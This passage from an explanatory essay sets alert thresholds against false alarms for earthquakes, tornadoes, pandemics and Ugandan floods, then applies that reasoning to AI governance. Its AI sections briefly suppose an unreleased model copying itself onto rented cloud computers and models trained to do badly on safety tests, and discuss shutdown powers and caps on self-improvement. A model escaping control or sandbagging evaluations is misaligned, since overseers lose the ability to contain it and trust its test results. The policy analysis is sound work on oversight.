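Member states have since added a second, higher level of alert. Under amendments they adopted in June 2024, which took effect in September 2025, the WHO's director-general can declare a "pandemic emergency". The definition covers diseases that are already spreading widely and overwhelming health systems, as well as those at high risk of doing so, so the director-general can declare one before that happens. The new level may help governments tell a regional emergency from a global one, but it doesn't give the WHO a milder first step for an outbreak like the one in Guinea.

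### Buying seconds in an earthquake

Earthquake alerts work because electronic messages travel faster than seismic waves. Sensors near the fault detect the first tremors, a computer estimates how hard the ground will shake elsewhere, and people farther away get a few seconds to take cover. But large and small earthquakes begin in much the same way, so a rupture that will reach magnitude 8 has to grow for many seconds before anyone can tell it from a small one.

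Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, calculated how much notice a system could give if it needed no time to process data or send messages. In one scenario, a magnitude 8 rupture begins off the coast of northern California and runs south towards San Francisco. The paper measures shaking as a percentage of g, the acceleration due to gravity, where 2 percent feels light and 20 percent is very strong. Residents who asked for an alert only when predicted shaking reached 20 percent of g would get 8 seconds' notice. They would get 19 seconds with a threshold of 10 percent, 33 seconds with 5 percent and 48 seconds with 2 percent.

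If someone needs 3 seconds to get under a table, and a real system needs 2 seconds to detect the earthquake and send the alert, 5 seconds of the possible warning time are gone before that person is under cover. Sending alerts when only light shaking is expected gives people longer notice, but most earthquakes expected to cause light shaking never go on to cause strong shaking.

Lowering the alert threshold doesn't give everyone much more warning. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Türkiye in February 2023 with three different alert thresholds. Very close to the epicentre, the alerts arrived at almost the same time under all three.

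A second reason to alert early is that even when a system knows an earthquake's size and location exactly, the shaking at any one place is often half or twice what it predicts. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, considered a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20 percent of g. They calculated that alerting this user only when the predicted shaking passes 20 percent of g would miss 72 percent of the damaging earthquakes.

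Misses are common because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones. Only a tiny fraction of small earthquakes shake the ground much harder than predicted, but small earthquakes are so numerous that this fraction causes most of the damaging shaking at a given spot.

Whether a lower threshold is worth its false alarms depends on what the user does when the alert comes. Let h be the share of damaging earthquakes that the alerts catch, q the share of alerts that are real, and r the preventable damage divided by the cost of acting. The formula in the 2019 paper then simplifies to

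share of preventable losses saved = h × (1 − 1/(rq))

The alerts break even when q equals 1/r, which is the cost-loss rule again. The table applies the formula to two users. In the paper's example, a printing firm spends $200 to stop its presses and prevents $1,000 of damage, so r is 5. For someone who ducks under a desk, r might be 100.

| Alert when predicted shaking passes | Damaging earthquakes caught | False alerts | Losses saved, r = 5 | Losses saved, r = 100 |
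|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.6% of g | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 28% | 31% | 20% | 28% |
| 8.2% | 73% | 70% | 24% | 71% |
| 6.4% | about 84% | 79% | about 4% | 80% |

The person with the desk should choose the lowest threshold in the table and accept that four in five alerts will be false. The best threshold for the printer is 8.2 percent, and at the next one down, interruptions cancel nearly all the benefit. Minson and colleagues doubt that such alerts are much use for an action as expensive as an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, which costs more than $250 million.

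### Do people stop listening?

The calculation for earthquakes assumes that repeated alerts don't change how people respond. American tornado warnings are the best test of this assumption because about three in four are false. The weather service warns of about seven in ten tornadoes, usually around ten minutes ahead.

*The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that between 1996 and 2004 Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings, worth $2.7 billion. Warnings then covered whole counties. Since 2007 forecasters have instead outlined the area in the storm's path, so a false alarm interrupts fewer people.

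Researchers disagree about whether false alarms also make people ignore later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, even after accounting for the tornado's strength and how much notice the warning gave.

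Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect. They surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern states and matched their answers to their counties' warning records. Neither the actual false-alarm rate in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken shelter or other precautions. People also underestimated the false-alarm rate, putting it at 39 percent on average when the real figure for their counties was about 87 percent.

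People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say that they had acted, which Lim and colleagues call counterintuitive. One possible explanation is that people who took shelter during a false alarm remember it better than those who did not.

After a false alarm, 58 percent of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, but 55 percent said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. If a warning gives ten minutes' notice, spending a few minutes looking out of the window to check can use up much of that time.

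Simmons and Sutter's result deserves more weight on the question of harm because it uses casualty figures, whereas surveys depend on what people remember or wish to report. But areas with many false alarms may differ from other areas in ways their comparison didn't capture. Surveys also disagree with one another. A 2015 survey discussed by Lim and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although they were no better at guessing the true rate. False alarms probably reduce response in some places, but clearly not enough to make warnings useless at a false alarm rate of 75 percent.

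The weather service has tried being more cautious about issuing tornado warnings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning but had not become more skilful. They issued fewer false alarms, but they also missed more tornadoes and gave shorter notice. The service's performance against its official targets reflects this. Commerce Department OIG's *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (2025), a review by the department's inspector general, found that the service had met its false-alarm target in nine of the last twelve years but had consistently missed its targets for detection and length of notice. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor that there is merit in reducing false alarms, which fits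 his casualty research, since people have to believe a warning for it to save them.

More notice isn't always better. According to Black and Ashley (2011), earlier research found that tornado casualties fell as notice increased to about 15 minutes. With longer notice, deaths were higher than with no warning, possibly because people decided that the alarm was false when no tornado appeared. The weather service's newer forecasting system can give up to two hours' notice, according to *2025 In a Flash* (2025), a report by NSSL, which developed the system. Forecasters used it to alert local first responders before a strong tornado in Missouri in March 2025. Emergency crews can use two hours of uncertain notice to prepare, even though a family sheltering in a cellar may give up after twenty minutes.

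### Agreeing how often to act in vain

Aid agencies used to raise money after a flood. Under *forecast-based financing*, a donor sets the money aside beforehand and releases it when a forecast passes an agreed trigger. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Uganda Red Cross set up such a scheme in the north-east of the country with German funding.

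The staff first chose which actions to take, then asked how many times out of ten they would accept taking each one needlessly. For three actions, they settled on about five. Each action takes time to complete and has a *lifetime*, the period for which it protects people afterwards.

| Action | Time to complete | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Hand out water containers, soap and chlorine tablets | 4 days | 30 days |
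| Dig drainage trenches around homes | 4 days | 90 days |
| Move food to storage on high ground | 7 days | 30 days |

They also considered evacuation but dropped it. About a quarter of those asked would not accept even one unnecessary evacuation, because of the political and reputational damage. Evacuation might save more lives than providing soap, but the forecasts could never be free of false alarms.

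The lifetimes changed how the Red Cross counted errors. Suppose a flood is forecast for Monday but the river doesn't rise until Saturday. Trenches dug by Monday still work on Saturday, so the action was not in vain even though the forecast was wrong. For the same reason, the scheme doesn't pay for new trenches while the old ones still work.

The planners then needed to set a danger level. The main project area had no river gauge, so Coughlan de Perez and colleagues compared the output of a global river model with Red Cross records and newspaper reports of floods. They defined a flood as a flow above the 95th percentile of the model's values. With a threshold below the 93rd percentile, years without any disaster would have started to count as flood years. With one above the 99th, hardly any years would have counted.

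Finally, they tested triggers at a 30, 50 and 70 percent forecast chance of flooding, using about five and a half years of daily records from the only gauge in the region. With so few floods in the record, they couldn't be sure that any of these triggers would meet the promised limit of no more than half of all actions being in vain. They estimated the chance of exceeding that limit in the long run at 24, 19 and 18 percent, respectively. Raising the trigger hardly helped, because most of the uncertainty came from the shortage of data. A later project analysed 21 years of past forecasts to help the Uganda Red Cross choose triggers and locations, according to PreventionWeb.

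The scheme released money for the first time in November 2015, and one of the project areas reported flooding afterwards, but a single success is weak evidence that the scheme works. The agreed figure of 50 percent may also be unreliable, since people asked for a probability often say fifty-fifty when they mean that they don't know. Even so, staff who have agreed in advance to be wrong half the time can defend delivering soap that turns out not to be needed, and they don't have to argue about the forecast while the river is rising.

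### Borrowing from these systems for AI

An AI company or regulator could run the Ugandan exercise almost unchanged. It would list the possible responses, from booking extra testers to withholding a model, and ask the people responsible how often they would accept each one proving unnecessary. They might accept extra testing that proved unnecessary nine times in ten, but accept withholding a model unnecessarily only one time in ten. The company or regulator would use these answers to set a separate trigger for each response, and would have them on record before the first false alarm.

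Counting how long safeguards stay useful would also make the scoring fairer. Suppose a trigger fires, a company takes 18 months to build safeguards, and the danger arrives 30 months after the trigger. The alarm would count as false on an 18-month forecast. But if the safeguards stay useful for two years after completion, they will still be working when the danger arrives, so the company will not have built them in vain.

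Austin's staging is harder to copy for AI. The city could take its steps in order of cost because each took effect within weeks, but the slowest AI protections have to start first, whatever they cost. With the invented hazard level of 190 and growth of 14 points a year, safeguards that take 18 months must begin at 169, while outside tests that take three months can wait until 186.5. The more expensive step therefore comes first, when the evidence is weakest. Companies can reduce this problem by splitting the slow work into a less expensive part, such as designing and testing safeguards, and a more expensive part, such as running them for every user.

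The earthquake result may also apply to AI if tests are imprecise and weaker models far outnumber stronger ones. Suppose 100 models score just below a threshold and each has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, while five models score above it and each has an 80 percent chance. On average, five dangerous models would score below the threshold and four above it, so a regulator who examined only the models above it would miss more than half of the dangerous ones.

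AI lacks the repeated alarms needed to estimate a false-alarm rate precisely. If 750 of 1,000 tornado warnings are false, the true rate is almost certainly between 72 and 78 percent. If three of four AI alarms are false, the true rate could be anywhere from 19 to 99 percent, which is too wide a range to tell whether the triggers kept to an agreed limit of 50 percent. Simulation doesn't fill this gap. Minson and colleagues also had to simulate their earthquakes, because strong shaking is rare in the records, but they knew from thousands of measurements how far shaking differs from predictions. No comparable record exists of how AI test scores relate to real harm.

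Issuing an alert doesn't change an earthquake, so seismologists can check afterwards whether each alert was accurate. Epidemics are closer to AI in this respect. Austin's lockdown changed the course of the surge, so researchers can only estimate from a model what would have happened without it. Unlike a virus, however, an AI company can react to a published threshold. If its next model seems likely to cross the threshold, the company can release it earlier, train it to score differently on the test, or lobby for a higher threshold.

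## Shortening the response or slowing the approach

A trigger is early enough if the lead time is at least as long as the response time. Firing earlier is one way to achieve this. The other two are responding faster and slowing the growth of capability.

The safety buffer is the growth rate times the response time, so reducing either one shrinks it. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an 18-month response needs a buffer of 21 points. Cutting the response to 6 months shrinks the buffer to 7 points, while halving growth instead shrinks it to 10.5. The last column of the table adds the 95 percent margin from the earlier example, assuming that cutting the response to 6 months also cuts the uncertainty about the response time from 6 months to 2.

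| Growth per year | Response | Buffer | Buffer with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 18 months | 21 | 34 |
| 14 points | 6 months | 7 | 12 |
| 7 points | 18 months | 10.5 | 19 |
| 7 points | 6 months | 3.5 | 7.5 |

With the invented hazard level of 190, a government able to respond in six months could wait until the best score reached 178 instead of acting at 156, and would have much better evidence by then. If the best score has already passed the trigger, it is too late to fire earlier, and the only options left are to shorten the response or slow the approach.

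### Preparing before the trigger fires

The 18-month response consisted of 3 months to notice, 3 to decide and 12 to implement. To reach six months, a government might cut these to 1, 1 and 4 months. It could notice sooner with evaluators who already work inside the companies, and decide sooner with a law that specifies who may act and on what evidence. Implementation takes less time if staff, contracts and tested safeguards are ready. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends choosing auditors in advance and settling what they may see.

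It is hard to know what to prepare. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, as Covid-19 did. Amodei describes a similar problem with Anthropic's safety policy. He writes that if a company fixes a list of requirements early, the ones that matter very little can easily take up 95 percent of the effort.

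Mengesha and colleagues therefore look for abilities that would help a government in many kinds of crisis. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers today, someone would have to notice, an agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need the legal authority to order the cloud company to switch the machines off.

They choose scenarios for variety instead of likelihood, in four classes: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control of an AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power. In each class they ask three either-or questions, such as whether the harm is intended, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. They do this to avoid the bias of an older American list, in which 12 of 15 planning scenarios were about terrorism.

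Raters then assess one government capability at a time, such as containing a deployed model. They judge whether it applies to the scenario, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. Finally, they score its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

So far the team has rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and it considers the results tentative. In the vast majority of cases, the raters thought the government couldn't use the capability in time without preparing it first. The gaps were widest for loss of control and concentration of power. For biological attacks and cyberattacks, existing institutions could already do part of the work.

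Loss of control was also the most demanding class. In some of its scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute. If each of the 12 has a 90 percent chance of being ready, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are ready is only 28 percent. A single slow step can also delay the whole response. A government that can find a rogue model in an hour still needs three weeks to respond if it takes that long to get a court order.

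The capabilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules the team tried. A government could start building them before deciding which crisis worries it most. But they seldom stop a crisis by themselves. The team judged mobilising institutions decisive in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing deployed systems.

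### Steps up and steps down

Under the cost-loss rule, each step in a response can have its own trigger. The figures here are invented.

| Step | Cost | Loss averted if the danger is real | Act if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book testers and draft orders | $10 million | $1 billion | 1% |
| Run safeguards for every user | $200 million | $4 billion | 5% |
| Withhold the model | $5 billion | $20 billion | 25% |

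If a precursor test puts the chance of danger at 10 percent, that justifies the first two steps but not the third. If a trial with novices then finds no effect and the chance falls to about 2 percent, the company can switch the safeguards off and keep the testers. Slow steps are an exception because they may have to begin while the evidence is still weak.

Rules for ending a response are harder to write for AI than for epidemics. A city can lift restrictions when hospital admissions fall, but a model doesn't lose its abilities, so an AI rule has to name other evidence, such as a negative trial or proof that hospitals and power companies have repaired the flaws a model could exploit.

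The value for standing down should also be lower than the value for acting. If safeguards go on at 5 percent and come off at 4.9, every new test result could switch them on or off. Taking them off at 3 percent avoids most of this switching.

A measure can also have a fixed end date, after which it lapses unless officials renew it. This suits a halt based on thin evidence, but is much less suitable for safeguards against a proven ability, because a missed deadline or a deadlocked legislature would remove protection that people still need.

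### California's emergency powers

California's proposals of November 2026 are a useful test case because they would prepare a response before anyone needs it. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main proposals. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline safety standards, require independent testing from training onwards, and have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

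None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

A shutdown order is quick and reversible, so a false alarm does limited harm. Verified procedures matter as much as the legal power, since an order is useless if nobody at the company knows how to carry it out. But the state can act only on incidents it knows about. California law currently gives developers up to 15 days to report a critical safety incident that poses no imminent danger, according to the text on CounselStack. Even if the state could decide and shut a model down within a day, the whole response might take 16 days. The break-in at Hugging Face didn't have to be reported at all. The recommendations would expand incident reporting,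 which could save more time than the shutdown power.

The trigger is the weakest part of these emergency powers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that deciding what is an "emergency" requires judgement rather than measurement. The same is true of "serious and immediate danger" in the SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal outlined a day after California's. Officials would have to decide under pressure what meets these standards. The article advises companies to write down the observable events that would trigger each level of response, then run drills and record how long a shutdown takes and what else stops working.

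The cap on self-improvement could also come too late. California describes the danger as a model designing its own successor without human input. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores were already rising almost twice as fast as before while people still directed the research. A cap that applied only once research continued without human input would not address that acceleration.

### Buying a year or two

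If models approach critical levels more slowly, there is more time for every response, including those that nobody has prepared. Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make the models safe.

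In the running example, the best score is 169 and the hazard level is 18 months away. Delaying it by one year would require growth to slow from 14 points a year to 8.4, and delaying it by two years would require growth to slow to 6. Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators wouldn't slow growth themselves, but without them nobody could verify that a company was keeping to a limit.

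Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a speed limit on self-improvement and rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that once Anthropic has trained a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable, though safety researchers can use it at once. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

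Such a wait gains less time than its length suggests, because research continues with the previous model. If the new model would make research f times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days delays progress by

W × (1 − 1/f)

For a model that speeds research up by 10 percent, a 14-day wait gains little more than a day, and a 90-day wait about eight days. If the model would double the speed of research, the same waits gain 7 and 45 days. The rule gains the most time when self-improvement is fastest, but even then one 14-day wait is very short compared with an 18-month response. Parekh also lists capability thresholds among Amodei's principles. This stronger measure would block the training or deployment of more capable models unless safety improved to match, and could provide as much time as the safety work needed.

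### Compute shares and older models

The AI Futures Project offers several ways to slow American companies. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government would enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The pause lasts until the government lifts it, and progress that companies can't yet use builds up in the meantime, as it would under a loss limit.

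A longer-lasting version sets minimum shares of a company's computing power for certain uses, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results and code the company publishes. Publication discourages cheating, because a company that used the safety share for capabilities research would pay the full cost while its rivals also benefited. Only 5 percent would be left for declared capabilities research, and the project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities by the same amount as that 5 percent.

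As a rough illustration, suppose companies now spend 60 percent of their computing power on improving capabilities, and that the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of that amount. Cutting the share to 10 percent would slow growth from 14 points a year to 5.7. The hazard level would then be 44 months away instead of 18, a gain of more than two years.

Fixed shares provide most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the project considers time more valuable later, when risks are higher and AI can help with safety research. It therefore suggests indexing the rule to capability. Auditors would test internal models, ideally on something like the Epoch Capabilities Index with some private benchmarks, and the government would adjust the shares if progress was too fast. The gain depends on the pace the government chooses. Auditors would also have to check that companies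 weren't training models to do badly on the tests.

A third proposal would let companies use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. At the recent pace, the models used for research would be 10.5 points behind the frontier. If research with the newest models would go twice as fast as with nine-month-old ones, the rule would halve the pace for as long as that remained true, adding 18 months to the 18 in the example. If the newest models would speed up research by only 10 percent, the rule would add less than two months. People who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid can therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow research only slightly. The rule would also give the public time with new models before companies used them to build the next ones.

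The AI Futures Project is confident that AI development should slow down aggressively once companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to slow down aggressively now, but agree on starting with moderate pilots. Waiting for the milestone is risky because more dangerous ones may have passed by the time everyone agrees it has been reached.

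### Rivals who don't slow down

President Trump has defended light regulation by citing competition with China (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). Such competition is a serious objection to slowing development to gain lead time, because the hazard arrives with whichever developer reaches it first.

Suppose the American leaders stand at 169 and a rival is eight months behind, at about 160. If both grow by 14 points a year, the Americans reach 190 in 18 months. If the Americans halve their pace and the rival doesn't, the Americans take 36 months and the rival gets there first, in 26. The slowdown therefore delays the first arrival at 190 by eight months, which is the length of the American lead.

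The AI Futures Project replies that China would slow down too, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. It estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if they stopped. The companies could speed up again before losing the lead, and use the time to protect their models from theft. On these estimates, a purely American slowdown would gain a year or so at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. The two-year gain from compute shares would therefore need China's cooperation.

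### Standing powers and delayed benefits

A government could use an emergency power to punish a company it dislikes, or keep using it after the danger has passed. Amodei would limit the power to block a model to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the others), with protections against political favouritism. The AI Futures Project prefers compute shares to risk assessments for guarding against such abuse. A share applies equally to every leading company and an outsider can check it, whereas bias in an assessor's judgement is hard to prove. Courts can provide another check without lengthening the response if they hold a hearing within days after an order rather than before it.

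Governments can still intervene if such powers are never created. In June 2026 the US government issued a directive to halt foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses this as a case of the government acting without a settled system. A power with written limits is probably safer than one that officials improvise.

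A similar worry applies to companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. That is a good reason to put the limits in law and let outsiders verify compliance, as Amodei himself proposes.

The drawback of a slowdown that is hardest to dismiss is the delay in AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a year of AI's benefits is worth $500 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a one-year slowdown has to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 5 percentage points to be worthwhile.

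The harm from a slowdown depends on which benefits it delays. Compute shares would leave existing models in use, and might make them cheaper, since companies would have to devote most of their chips to customers. New drugs take most of a decade to approve, so a government could make up for a one-year AI slowdown there by shortening the approval process by a year. Amodei suggests that regulators start setting standards now for using AI simulations to replace some animal tests and to choose doses.
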